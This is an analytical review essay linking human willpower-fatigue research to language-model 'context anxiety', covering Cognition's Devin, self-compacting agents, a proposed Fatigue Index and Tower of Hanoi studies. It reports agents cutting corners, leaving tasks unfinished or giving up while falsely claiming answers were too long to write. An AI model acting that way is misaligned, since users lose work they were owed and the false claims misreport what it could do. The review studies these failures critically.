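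Their first study had 60 participants, who filled in the questionnaire, did an easy or hard letter task, and then named the ink colours of conflicting colour words. Only those who believed willpower is limited made more errors after the hard task. But Carruth and colleagues noticed that the published statistics seem to treat 1,440 answers, 24 from each person, as if they came from 1,440 people. A careless participant makes many errors, so counting each one as independent evidence makes a result look much stronger than it is.

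When Carruth and colleagues repeated the study with 187 people, they found neither depletion nor the predicted effect of belief. One analysis linked belief to errors in the opposite direction, but the link disappeared when they removed one participant who got 61.5 percent of the difficult items wrong. Their study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more, so it can't rule out a smaller one. They had also dropped the blurred text that Job's team gave the hard-task group. Job suggested to them that sloppy-looking materials may make people feel free to slack off later, though the original paper doesn't mention this purpose. If the effect depends on blurred text, it is much narrower than its fame suggests.

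Miyake and Carruth then reviewed thirteen studies that measured people's willpower beliefs, including the original, their own replication and the 2021 test. Eight found no effect of belief on depletion. Of the other five, only one clearly supported Job's claim, and two showed the opposite, with more depletion among people who thought willpower was unlimited. No study that gave the questionnaire at the end found the effect. Asking people about running out of willpower at the start might suggest the idea to them, although several studies that did so found no effect either.

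The review left out experiments that changed people's beliefs, which are better evidence about whether belief affects performance. These do not all show that believing willpower is unlimited helps. In a 2012 experiment, Vohs and colleagues led some people to believe this, and the benefit vanished or reversed after four depleting tasks. In 2016, Clarkson and colleagues also found that the belief can harm self-control. They proposed that its effect depends on how easily supporting thoughts come to mind and works through perceived mental fatigue. Miyake and Carruth call this intriguing but point out that Clarkson's team did not test it with a depleting task.

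### What a feeling of fatigue is for

Whether a report of fatigue is accurate depends on what fatigue is supposed to indicate. On the limited-resource theory, fatigue indicates how much of the resource is left, though in the revised version it is only an estimate. A person who feels exhausted with plenty left has misjudged the amount. Lurquin and Miyake object that the revised theory never specifies when the brain's "central governor" will save energy and when it will use it, so almost any result fits the theory.

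In Inzlicht and Schmeichel's motivational view, and a related one from Robert Kurzban and colleagues, fatigue is a signal to change priorities. If so, "I'm too tired" is misleading about what a person can do, though quite informative about what they will do next. The nearly identical motivation ratings in 2021 count against this view, to the extent that such ratings can be trusted. *A Schema-Activation Approach to Failure and Success in Self-Control* adds that anxious people do worse on tests when depleted, even though they badly want to do well.

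It proposes that people have a fatigue schema, a stored bundle of knowledge, feelings and habits about being tired. Noticing that a task has become effortful, or imagining effort, can activate the schema. Once active, it makes people save energy, even if they aren't aware of feeling tired. In one of the paper's examples, healthy people who saw hidden cues about flu walked more slowly and learned less, but did not report more fatigue. The schema would explain why reports and performance sometimes don't match. But the theory is hard to refute, because unconscious fatigue can account for any case in which people say they feel fine.

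### Borrowing the design

We can't use any of these numbers to estimate how much a mistaken belief should change a language model's performance. The 2010 average was probably inflated, and Clarkson's effects come from one team. Varying the state and the message separately is still useful, because this method works whether or not self-control draws on a resource.

The replications also show that researchers need evidence that they changed the state, such as a token count, apart from the drop in performance they hope to explain. They should ask for the report before the test and include a comparison group that isn't asked, in case the question itself changes the result. They should also avoid treating a thousand responses from one model to the same twenty prompts as a thousand independent cases, which would repeat the mistake with the 1,440 answers.

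## Coding agents that misjudge how much room they have left

In September 2025, the software company Cognition rebuilt Devin, its coding agent, around Anthropic's new model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. The software around it, called a harness, passes those results to the model and manages its context window. Cognition's engineers noticed that, as the window filled up, the new model began to summarise its work unprompted and made quicker decisions to finish. They called this context anxiety, and *Lost in Context*, a later puzzle study, credits them with the term.

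Cognition described the problem in a blog post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges*, and Nolan (2025) reported the findings for *Fortune* in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Cognition's engineers saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of room, even though plenty remained. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". This precision is misleading because an exact number looks like a reading from a counter, but a language model can write one as easily as a round number.

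### A false limit that helped

Sonnet 4.5 normally had a context window of 200,000 tokens, but Anthropic let some customers try a million-token window. Cognition turned on the larger window and capped its use at 200,000 tokens. According to Nolan, the shortcuts stopped and the model went back to working normally.

The likely reason is the automatic notes that Anthropic's service gave Sonnet 4.5 about its remaining tokens. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, documentation from that autumn, these counted down from 200,000 by default and from 1,000,000 with the larger window on. If the agent had used 150,000 tokens, the note would give 50,000 remaining with the standard window and 850,000 with the larger one. Under Cognition's cap, the agent could use only 50,000 more in either case, so the larger window changed how much room the agent believed it had but not how much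 it could use.

Clarkson's feedback similarly changed what people heard about a task they had already done. The table applies the same two-by-two design to the Cognition case.

| Room the agent can use | Believes it has little | Believes it has plenty |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | Shortcuts and unfinished tasks | Normal work |
| Little | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

Cognition's observations fill only the top row, which corresponds to Clarkson's rested people. Like those people, the model worked worse when it believed it was running out. Clarkson's surprising results came from people who had done the hard task, so any similar reversal in the model would appear in the bottom row.

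A reversal there would also be harder to interpret than Clarkson's. An agent that knows it has only 10,000 usable tokens left can save its work and write a summary, while one that believes it has 810,000 may start a large change and hit the cap halfway through. Accurate information would be enough to explain why the first agent did better, even if it had no inner feeling for the message to explain away.

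Cognition published no figures for the effect. We don't know how many runs its engineers looked at, how far off the estimates were, or whether the estimates changed along with the behaviour when they enabled the larger window. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reports improvements of 18 percent in planning and 12 percent in overall test scores, but these are for the switch to the new model and don't isolate the effect of the larger window. The case is good evidence that a developer saw the problem and found a workaround, but much weaker evidence of how large or common the problem was.

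If the service gave the model a correct count after every tool call, such as running a command, it is unclear why the model underestimated how much room it had left. It may have had to guess between updates, especially when it wrote a lot before the next tool call, or it may have given the updates too little weight. Comparing its estimates just after an update with its later ones would help distinguish these explanations.

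### How a model learns its budget

A message to the model can include the number of tokens it has left, and training affects how the model uses that number. Without such a message, the model has to guess.

Anthropic now lists four models that receive the automatic notes: Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, and the newer Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The notes for the two newer models give a budget of a million tokens, so a developer who limits either model to 200,000 to save money recreates Cognition's mismatch, perhaps without realising it.

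Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that for many of the company's other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, a developer can instead set a token budget for a single job. The model then receives a running countdown that covers its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. In the documentation's example, the model gets 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command, 6,800 on that command's results and a second command, and 7,200 on the last results and its report, which leaves 81,000. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish what it is doing.

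A countdown like this can be too high if the developer's own software replaces the conversation with a summary partway through. Anthropic's server then has no record of what the model used before the summary, so the countdown restarts from the full amount unless the developer sends the correct remainder. A countdown that is too low could matter more for performance. The model reasons less as its budget runs down, so it would put less effort into a problem regardless of the true limit.

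Dustin's AI Lab's *What Anthropic Did This Time* (2026) relays users' complaints from April 2026 that Claude had begun giving shorter answers and stopping mid-task because its token budget was low. Users searched their logs and found a message giving "40000 tokens left", a fixed number unrelated to their actual usage. These complaints fit illusory fatigue well, but the evidence is a blogger's summary of forum posts. No one compared the same tasks with and without the message, and people who already suspect a cause will notice the sessions that fit it.

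Training is harder to observe from outside. Anthropic wrote that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to use the notes about remaining room to keep working until the end of a task, and compared a model without them to a contestant on a cooking show with no clock. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 do nearly the opposite. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, the blogger Kellogg (2025) suspected that Anthropic had trained the habits of its coding tool into the model, since that tool also summarises long conversations and keeps notes in files. If he is right, summarising near the limit was partly a learned routine that the model's belief about its remaining room triggered at the wrong time.

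When models have to guess how much context they have used, they can err in the opposite direction from the one Cognition saw. *Context Language Models* found that Sonnet 4.6 underestimated its context use. So a general inability to count tokens can't explain context anxiety by itself.

### Starting again with an empty window

When a conversation gets too long, a harness can replace the older part with a summary so that the agent can continue. Developers call this compaction. It frees a large part of the context window, so an agent that is hurrying because it is short of room should stop hurrying afterward.

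Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up its work too early after compaction, even though compaction had freed room in its context window, so its engineers had the harness start a fresh agent with an empty window and a set of handover notes. Anthropic's explanation for the early wrapping up is that compaction does not give the agent a clean slate. The summary may still read like the late stage of a long project, when people usually write about wrapping up.

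Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent on BrowseComp, a web-search test, regardless of the size of its compaction budget. A model that always hurried could show this pattern, as could one that wrote poor summaries. The second explanation fits better with Anthropic's statement that later models got better at choosing what to remember.

The behaviour was gone when the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the restarts had become "dead weight". The engineers gave no measurements, but their observations agree with Cognition's about Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had the least reason to publicise the fault.

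### Models that manage their own context

In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a command for replacing any stretch of their history with a summary. They used NVIDIA's open-source harness NOOA, which kept the original text so that a model could fetch it again later. They tested the models on 90 questions about US government finances, which required searching a large set of documents, and on 22 machine-learning competitions, with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

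For comparison, the harness compacted the history itself once it reached 80 percent of the budget. When the models decided when to compact, they saw a live indicator of their context use and got a warning close to the limit. The researchers also told them to consider compacting only once they reached 85 percent.

That last instruction mattered a great deal. The table shows the median fullness of the context when a model first compacted it.

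| Model | Budget | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | About 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed less. Without the instruction, Opus 5.5 typically began summarising after about 20,000 tokens, with more than 100,000 still free.

Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety, but unlike in the Cognition case, the results don't show that the models misjudged how much room they had left. The models had an accurate indicator, and the study did not ask them how much room they thought they had. They may have had the right figure and compacted early anyway. The instruction also told them what to do about their state without giving them new information about it.

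Compacting early lowered some models' scores. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about eight points lower without the instruction than when the harness did the compacting. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 had no comparable drop. The larger of the two benchmarks has only 90 questions, so eight points there is about seven answers, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences.

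When room really was scarce, models often benefited from controlling their own context. At a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 36 million input tokens, compared with 62 million under the harness, and scored slightly higher, at 43 percent against 41. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 21 to 56 percent on the document questions at the same budget. It also compacted its context the most, by a median factor of 3.7, and retrieved archived material after 19 percent of its compactions. When the window is large, however, keeping the context small can discard useful evidence.

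Opus 5.5 also behaved in a way closer to the original complaint. At a 64,000-token budget, it usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, while the other models mostly compacted and continued. This does not quite contradict Anthropic's finding that the problem had gone in Opus 4.5, because that was an earlier model in a different harness. The warning was accurate, since the context was nearly full. But treating a full window as the end of the task may have been a mistake, because Opus could have made room with a single command, and at small budgets it did worse than when the harness compacted for it.

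### Do length penalties teach models to save tokens?

Devoto and colleagues suggest that models learn to save tokens during training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and gets rewards for good attempts, and some penalise attempts that run too long. Kimi K3, for example, received a reward of −1 whenever it exceeded the token budget for a problem. A model trained this way might keep saving tokens even when there is no penalty for using more.

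The idea would explain why an accurate indicator did not stop Kimi K3 from compacting early. It fits Sonnet 4.5 less well, because its shortcuts stopped when the stated limit changed, which suggests they depended on the figure it was given. Both could be true of the same model if a training penalty led it to hurry whenever a figure looked low.

So far this is a conjecture about one model with a known penalty, and the researchers say they do not know how the four models were trained. It is also unclear why a penalty on the length of an attempt would encourage compaction, since writing a summary frees space in the window but adds tokens to the attempt. Researchers could settle much of the question by training two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing when each first compacts.

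### If the work really gets worse

An agent might be right to stop at 150,000 tokens, even with 50,000 left, if it makes more mistakes as its context window fills.

Models do perform worse as their context grows. Anthropic's warning about context rot applies to its current models, and its engineers also saw agents lose coherence on long tasks. *Lost in Context* cites Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), who found that models reasoned worse when the input was longer but the task was the same. TheSIZE of the decline varies by model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at retrieving information from long contexts, so a rule that suited one version may be too cautious for the next.

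A larger token budget can still help when quality declines with length. Under the harness, Kimi K3's score on the document questions rose from 41 to 52 percent when the budget doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The benefit of keeping more of its evidence outweighed any loss from working in a longer context.

The Cognition case gives a more direct reason to doubt that the model was responding to a decline in quality. Turning on the larger window did not shorten the conversation, so any loss of quality from length should have remained, yet the model stopped hurrying. It was apparently reacting to its estimate of how much room was left, whereas a sensible response to declining quality would have depended on how much text it had already processed.

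An agent that thinks it is running out of room can compact its context or hand over to a fresh agent, which at least shortens the context. If it instead skips tests and leaves half the job undone, the context is no shorter, and the user gets worse work than the agent might have produced by continuing, even with degraded performance.

### An index of "cognitive fatigue"

If a model says it is stopping because its work is getting worse, checking this claim requires a measure of decline that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure, the Fatigue Index, which combines three signals calculated at each token the model writes.

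The first signal is attention to the prompt. When a language model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and this signal measures how much of the weight goes to the original instructions. The second is entropy, which is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The third is drift, the distance between the model's current activations and its activations at the end of the prompt.

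The researchers convert each signal to a penalty between 0 and 1 and take a weighted average:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

The attention penalty is 1 minus the share of attention on the prompt. The entropy penalty is zero while entropy is between 3.8 and 5.0, and grows as entropy moves further outside that range. The drift penalty is the distance divided by a fixed maximum. Suppose a model gives the prompt 10 percent of its attention, its entropy is 1.9 (half the lower limit), and it has drifted 80 percent of the way to the maximum. The penalties are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the index is 0.735.

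To validate the index, Marwah and colleagues had OPT-2.7B, a small open model, write 27,405 answers to questions from three standard collections. The correlation between the index and how much each answer repeated itself was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the collection. For the first 20 tokens alone it was about 0.4, so the index was much better at describing a decline than at predicting one.

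On one collection, the researchers also tested whether the index could identify the most repetitive quarter of the answers. When an answer from that quarter was paired with one from the rest, the repetitive answer had the higher index about 98 percent of the time. The figure was 95 percent for entropy alone and 93 percent for drift alone. For low attention to the prompt, it was 31 percent, which is worse than chance, although this measure has the largest weight in the formula. The researchers defend the weight on the grounds that attention reflects whether a model is following its instructions, but they did not validate the index against instruction-following.

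The evidence for the index is weaker than the figures suggest. The researchers acknowledge that repetitive text is easy to predict and so tends to have low entropy, which means one ingredient of the index overlaps with the outcome. Drift starts at zero by definition and can only go up from there. The index also rose most sharply within the first five tokens, which is early for anything resembling fatigue. Answers were at most 120 tokens long, or less than a hundred words, and the nine models in the wider study had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nobody has shown that the index works on a coding agent 150,000 tokens into a job.

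In a separate test, the researchers examined length more directly by padding the prompt with neutral filler and leaving the question and evidence unchanged. With a context of 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the start, while with 192 tokens it stayed much higher. This shows that length alone changes one of the signals, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse as a result.

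Marwah and colleagues did not ask the models how they were doing, and no one appears to have compared a model's reports with this index or a similar one. The closest evidence comes from Martorell and Bianchi, who found that models' ratings of their own mood and focus were only weakly related to probe readings taken just before the models were asked.

Such a comparison would need to change the index while keeping the visible text the same. Lowering the model's numerical precision might do this. Marwah and colleagues report that storing a model's numbers less exactly disturbed its entropy but hardly affected attention or drift. Researchers could show the same long conversation to the original and lower-precision versions of a model and ask each whether its work was getting worse. If the answers differed in line with the index, that would be some evidence that the models' reports track it. If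 both versions gave the same answer, they were probably judging from the conversation.

Outsiders could do this only with open models, but companies such as Anthropic could do it with the commercial agents that tell users they are running low on room.

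## Models that give up on the Tower of Hanoi

Cognition's engineers saw context anxiety in a working product but published no measurements of it. Researchers at MIT later measured it with a puzzle whose answer has a known length. In *Lost in Context*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they concluded that models sometimes fail at problems they could solve because they overestimate how many tokens the solution needs. The models often gave up while claiming that the answer was too long, but the evidence that a mistaken estimate made them give up is much weaker.

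### How long the answer is

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the player must move all the others out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

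The models had to write every move on its own line, in the form "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". According to the researchers, a line takes about 13 tokens for most models and about 25 for Claude models, which split text differently.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 13 per move | Tokens at 25 per move (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 3,315 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13,299 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 53,235 | 102,375 |

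The two Claude models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the other four models between 60,000 and 128,000. A 10-disk answer fits easily within these limits. A 12-disk answer also fits within the other four models' limits. However, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which are limited to 60,000 tokens, would have fewer than 7,000 left for reasoning if reasoning counts towards the limit, as it usually does.

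The 12-disk answer exceeds the Claude models' length limit, although the researchers state that they chose the hardest puzzles so that the answers would fit. A Claude model that called this answer too long was therefore apparently right. Yet the researchers also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of the 12-disk problems, which should have been impossible. Two percent of the 30 problems they describe is also less than one problem, so the published figures can't all be correct.

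### Counting the claims

The researchers gave each of the six models 30 problems at each of nine disk counts, and 1,585 of the 1,620 runs were usable. A judge model then read the reasoning from each run and looked for claims that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. The researchers counted these length claims as a sign of context anxiety. They attributed a failure to context anxiety if the reasoning contained a length claim, and to lack of ability if it did not.

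| Model | Failures with a length claim | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, 8 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% | 29% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 34% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% | 22% |

Cognition noticed context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model made few claims about length here. Cognition's agent was far into a long job, while the puzzle began with a nearly empty context window. All six models date from 2025, so the figures are for an older generation.

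Length claims explain little of the difference in accuracy between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fewest but had the lowest accuracy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made the most and was more accurate than Gemini at every disk count from four to ten.

The judges were also fairly unreliable. Three people labelled 50 reasoning traces by hand and agreed only moderately (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measured against their consensus, the automatic method flagged 21.2 percent of the traces that contained no length claim and missed 20.0 percent of those that did. If the first error rate applied to every model, the method would flag at least a fifth of each model's failures. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are well below that, so the error rate must vary between models, and small differences in the table mean little.

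Claims about length can also mean different things. A model that says "This would exceed my output limit" is wrong about how much it can write, at least for ten disks. "Listing a thousand moves is impractical" may only be an opinion about what makes a useful answer. The judge's instructions covered both kinds of claim.

### An estimate made afterwards

After each run, the researchers showed the model its own solution and asked how many tokens the final answer contained, leaving out the reasoning. They then calculated a ratio:

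Token ratio = estimated tokens ÷ actual tokens

A ratio of 1 means an accurate estimate, and a higher ratio means an overestimate. To limit the effect of outliers, the researchers replaced the most extreme 1 percent of ratios at each end with less extreme values. The models overestimated by about 24 percent in runs with a length claim and underestimated by about 19 percent in the other runs. The researchers infer that a model expects the solution to need too many tokens and stops before making a real attempt.

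But the researchers asked for the estimate after the run, when the model could see the finished text. They measured how well it counted the tokens in that text, and its count may differ from the number it expected to need before it started. Because the estimate came after the run, giving up could also have affected the estimate, rather than the other way around.

Stopping early can raise the ratio even if the model's estimate stays the same. Suppose a model always estimates that a ten-disk answer takes 13,000 tokens. If it writes out all 1,023 moves, the ratio is about 1. If it writes 200 moves and adds "and so on", the answer has about 2,600 tokens and the ratio is 5. A model that always gave a mid-range number would produce the same pattern, because its estimate would be too high for short answers and too low for long ones. This is plausible because models in an earlier test repeatedly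 gave the same few figures when asked to count tokens.

Even if the models did expect to need 24 percent more tokens than necessary, the error would usually be too small to matter. For ten disks, it would raise the estimate from 13,300 tokens to about 16,500, and every model could write at least 60,000. A model with that limit would have to overestimate more than fourfold before the ten-disk answer seemed too long. An error of 24 percent could push the estimate past 60,000 only at 12 disks, where it would raise it from 53,000 tokens to 66,000.

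A mistaken belief about the limit would explain the behaviour better. A model that thinks it can write only 8,000 tokens would correctly conclude that it has no room for 13,300. Devoto and colleagues cite the MIT study as work on models that misjudge their remaining budget, but the MIT researchers did not ask the models how much they could write.

Clarkson's design suggests a way to test this. Researchers could give copies of a model the same ten-disk puzzle and the same real limit, but tell some that they can write 8,000 tokens and others 100,000. They could ask separate copies to forecast the answer's length before starting. If only the first group stopped early, the stated limit would be the cause, as it apparently was when Cognition turned on the larger context window.

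### Forecasts made before the work

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on 500 real software problems. The models could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of its output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as doing the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's cost more than twice as much as doing them.

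Some of these errors come from unpredictable variation between runs rather than poor self-knowledge. When the same model worked on the same problem four times, its longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest. Token use is much easier to predict for the Tower of Hanoi because a model can calculate the number of moves.

All eight models tended to underestimate how many tokens they would need, especially for the text they would have to read. Lin and colleagues found the same tendency in models partway through a task. A model that underestimates its token use should take on tasks it can't finish, rather than give up too soon. The overestimates on the Tower of Hanoi, if real, are an exception.

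When models estimate time, they err in the other direction. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four families of models on 68 tasks and found that they overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven. They predicted minutes, which a person might need, for work that took seconds. When asked afterwards, they were wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. Completing a task evidently doesn't give a model a reliable record of how long it took, which is another reason to be cautious about estimates collected after a run.

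Newer agents no longer give the same time estimates for themselves as for people. In *AgentTime* (2026), Anthropic's Fable predicted that a skilled human would need about four times as long as Fable would, and OpenAI's Sol predicted about three times as long as Sol would. They could have learned that agents are faster from text about AI agents, without access to their own speed.

### Lower accuracy and longer answers

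Accuracy varies by model and number of disks, so the MIT researchers adjusted for both when they compared runs with and without length claims. After the adjustment, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in runs with a claim. Among correct answers, those with a claim were about 2,300 tokens (54 percent) longer.

Part of the difference in accuracy follows by definition, because a model that writes that it won't list every move and then stops has failed the task. Some of the rest could come from runs that were already going badly. For example, a model that has lost track of the disks may start to write about how long the list is, but it would have failed anyway.

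The adjustment is also rough. It assumes that extra disks lower accuracy by the same amount for every model, but from six to eight disks, accuracy fell by 34 points for o4 Mini and 58 points for Gemini.

The difference in length has a similar problem. Every correct answer to a given puzzle must contain at least the minimum number of moves, so most of the extra tokens probably come from the reasoning. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a length claim, which could produce the association even if the claims have no effect.

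The researchers also asked models for the shortest path across grids from 5 × 5 to 12 × 12 squares. Runs with length claims were again less accurate, but correct answers with a claim were shorter than those without one, the opposite of the Tower of Hanoi result. The researchers still say the results mirror those from the Tower of Hanoi.

Claims that a solution is too long to write out are harder to justify on these grids. The prompt asked for one short line per step, such as "Move UP", and the largest grid needed about 24 lines. The researchers' estimate of 7,000 tokens assumes that the model redraws the whole grid at each step, and even that total is far below every model's limit.

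### Training a model without length claims

The MIT researchers also directly changed the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. This gives better evidence about causes than comparing runs. They took puzzle solutions by several models, kept the correct ones without a length claim, and trained GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning. They left out the final answers so that the model would not just learn lists of moves. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of reasoning drawn from all the correct solutions, including those with length claims.

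They trained the model on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones to see whether the effect carried over to new problems. They also tested it on grids, which were not in the training data. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers out of 30.

| Test | Before training | Trained without length claims | Trained on all correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
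| 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the filtered training added two correct answers at five disks and one at seven, which could easily be chance. At five disks, the gap between the filtered copy's 25 correct answers and the comparison copy's 14 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it arose mostly because the comparison copy did worse than the untrained model. On the 5 × 5 grid, the filtered training raised the number of correct answers from 1 to 9, but the comparison copy reached 7, so most of the gain came from training on correct reasoning in general.

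Removing reasoning that contained length claims probably changed the training data in other ways too. That reasoning tended to be longer and to come from harder puzzles and particular models, so the filtered set may have contained shorter reasoning about easier problems. Any of these differences could have made the filtered set better training material.

The training reduced length claims from 28 to 12 percent of runs at five disks, and from 63 to 34 percent at seven. Training can therefore change how often a model makes such claims without giving it more room. The drop does not show that the model's beliefs changed. The researchers had trained it on text that contained no length claims, so it may have learned to leave them out regardless of what it believed.

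The researchers planned to compare token estimates before and after training, but they report no results for them. Their method also can't detect a model that gives up without saying so, and would count that run as a lack of ability. Greater persistence after training also made some failed attempts longer, with the model sometimes writing as many as 38,000 tokens and still getting the answer wrong.

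### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers had already argued in 2025 about models giving up on this puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzle got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how such models reason.

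Critics replied that the models had declined to do the work. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave DeepSeek R1 a ten-disk puzzle. The model calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut. Goedecke also predicted that developers could train a model to persist, a year before the MIT researchers tried it. The blog post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles with nine or more disks. The model wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then listed incorrect moves without working through them.

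Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came closest to the later MIT hypothesis. He calculated that 64,000 tokens are enough to solve up to 12 disks at 10 tokens per move, noted that most models failed well before that, and suggested that they were "poorly calibrated" about how much they could write. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, models usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves without an error. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had Claude write most of the comment and later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes.

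Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the models went wrong long before they neared the output limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, within the first 100 or so. A model that was only saving space would have left a correct but unfinished list. This is a good reply to the idea that length alone caused the failures, but it isn't conclusive, because an early mistake can also result from giving up if Claude 3.7 Sonnet first decides that the task is too long and then writes moves carelessly.

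Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position where the last one had ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the puzzles it could not solve, although no single request needed a long answer. They tested only one model, with ten trials per puzzle size, but the result is hard to explain if models fail only because the full list of moves is too long.

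The blog post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet interprets giving up as good judgment, and arithmetic supports that view. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, has only a 36 percent chance of completing 1,023 moves. In the MIT study, DeepSeek R1 solved 5 percent of the ten-disk puzzles. If it had written that it would probably make a mistake, it would usually have been right. Its claim that the list was impossible to write was false if it meant that the list wouldn't fit, since the answer would have used less than a quarter of its length limit.

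## Telling a model that its effort is pointless

In the Tower of Hanoi studies, researchers had to infer what a model believed from what it wrote as it gave up. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) instead supplied the belief in a short message before a task, such as a warning that effort would make no difference. They then measured how motivated the model said it was, which tasks it chose and how well it did them.

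They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all old models by late 2026. The 1,305 tasks ranged from writing a mystery story to counting from one to a billion, and 169 required physical actions that no language model can perform.

Before each task, the model rated its motivation on a 100-point scale. In a separate session, it did the task in at most 1,000 tokens, then rated how motivated it had been. GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own, and scored each from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including completeness, creativity and apparent effort. The average of these seven scores measured performance.

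The researchers tested ten messages, eight of which were meant to motivate the models. Those eight promised $1,000, threatened a loss of money, threatened punishment, offered encouragement, or appealed to guilt, competition, legacy or a larger purpose. The other two called the task meaningless or futile. For comparison, the models also did every task with no message.

### Ratings, performance and choice

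When a model rated the same task twice, the ratings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. This doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a stock answer to a familiar question would be just as stable.

Models tended to do better on tasks for which they reported more motivation. Performance had a correlation of 0.33 with motivation ratings given before the task and 0.41 with ratings given after it. The correlations with answer length were weaker, at 0.18 to 0.30. Because these figures compare different tasks, they may partly reflect what the models can do. For example, a physical chore can get both a low rating and a poor answer because the model has no body to do it with.

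The researchers also asked 162 people how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of a person and at 0.39 with what they expected of an AI system. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people expected of humans but not of AI. Such a rating probably comes from what people have written about animal shelters.

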